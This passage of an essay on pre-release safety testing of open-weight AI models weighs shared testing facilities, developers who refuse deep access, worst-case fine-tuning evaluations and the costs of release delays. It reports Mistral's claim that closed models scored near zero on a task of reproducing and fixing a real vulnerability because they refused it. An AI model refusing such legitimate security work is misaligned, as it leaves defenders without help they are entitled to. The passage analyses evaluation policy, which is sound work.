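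Others have proposed parts of a shared facility. The ICML proposal for enclaves includes a pilot facility, and the Federation of American Scientists sees a role for federally funded research centres. Hurel and colleagues recommend shared standards and common access tiers. These would let an evaluator reuse one set of terms with many developers, which may help small companies as much as a shared facility would.

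A shared site would attract thieves, as a government facility does, because it would hold unreleased weights from several companies. This added risk matters more for developers that protect their own copies well. Suppose a small company has a 5% chance of losing its weights during the testing window and the shared site has a 0.5% chance (both figures are invented). Using the site raises the company's total risk to about 5.5%. For a well-defended company that starts at 0.5%, the same site doubles the risk to about 1%. Shared sites therefore make most sense for developers with the weakest security.

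A shared site would not end the shortage of testers. According to Hurel and colleagues, UK AISI assessed 30 models in two years, or one every three and a half weeks on average. Testing every strong open model at the site for four weeks would take several teams like UK AISI's, and few exist.

### Developers who refuse deep access

Some developers will let outsiders send prompts but not train or inspect the model. Evaluators should then at least ask for a helpful-only version with tools. Their report should also state that the developer ruled out fine-tuning, so readers don't mistake a good score for evidence about modified versions.

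Evaluators can also test the developer's earlier open models. If worst-case fine-tuning made the last release much better at hacking, it will probably do the same for the next one. This forecast is only rough, because the data and training methods change between releases, but evaluators can make it without anyone's permission.

Outsiders could still make it harder for developers to refuse testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Purchasing rules would have some effect on a company such as Mistral, which sells to the public sector, but almost none on a developer that gives its model away and doesn't want government customers, or on a foreign developer whose government doesn't care about audits. For those developers,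 testing after publication is the realistic option.

### Does a delay cost more than it saves?

Supporters of open models worry that safety controls will hold back useful releases. In an essay for the launch of Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg called on the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings about existential danger as self-serving, Cybernews reported.

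Mistral's argument about defenders is more substantial. In one test, a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then fix it. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Security teams that depend on a closed model can also lose access in the middle of an attack. Mistral uses this to argue for open weights, not against a testing period, but the argument also applies to a testing period because each week of delay leaves defenders without a tool that attackers may already have in some other form.

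The availability of comparable models strengthens the case. Large 4 scores 51% in Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind open models from Xiaomi (56%) and DeepSeek (57%). If attackers can already download a better model, withholding Large 4 for a month protects very little.

Mistral's release is also good evidence against this argument. Customers could use the model through the API from the first day, and selected security companies and authorities got a less restricted version before anyone could download the weights. The wait also overlapped with training that improved the model. The drawback was that people who needed to run the model on their own machines had to wait three weeks, which matters to some defenders but is small compared with a mistake that nobody can reverse. The cyber index scores also compare models as their developers released them, so they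 don't show which one would be most dangerous after fine-tuning.

Whether testing is worth the delay depends mostly on how likely the model is to be dangerous. The illustrative numbers in the expected-loss formula give a loss of 10 units for publishing without any test and about 2.2 for testing with a full copy, so testing is worthwhile unless the delay adds nearly 8 units of loss. If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, testing reduces the expected loss by only about 0.06 units, and even a short delay could outweigh that.

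Glimmer probably belongs nearer the second case. It scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' general index, slightly below the 38 scored by Qwen3.6 27B, a public model of similar size. Four weeks of deep testing would have been excessive, but a few days with a helpful-only version and some adapter training would have required little effort from Meta. For a model that might lead all open models in hacking or biology, four weeks is closer to the minimum. A developer has to know which case applies before choosing the length of the testing window, and general benchmarks are a poor guide to that. A sensible developer would run the quick tests on an early checkpoint and set the publication date after seeing the results.
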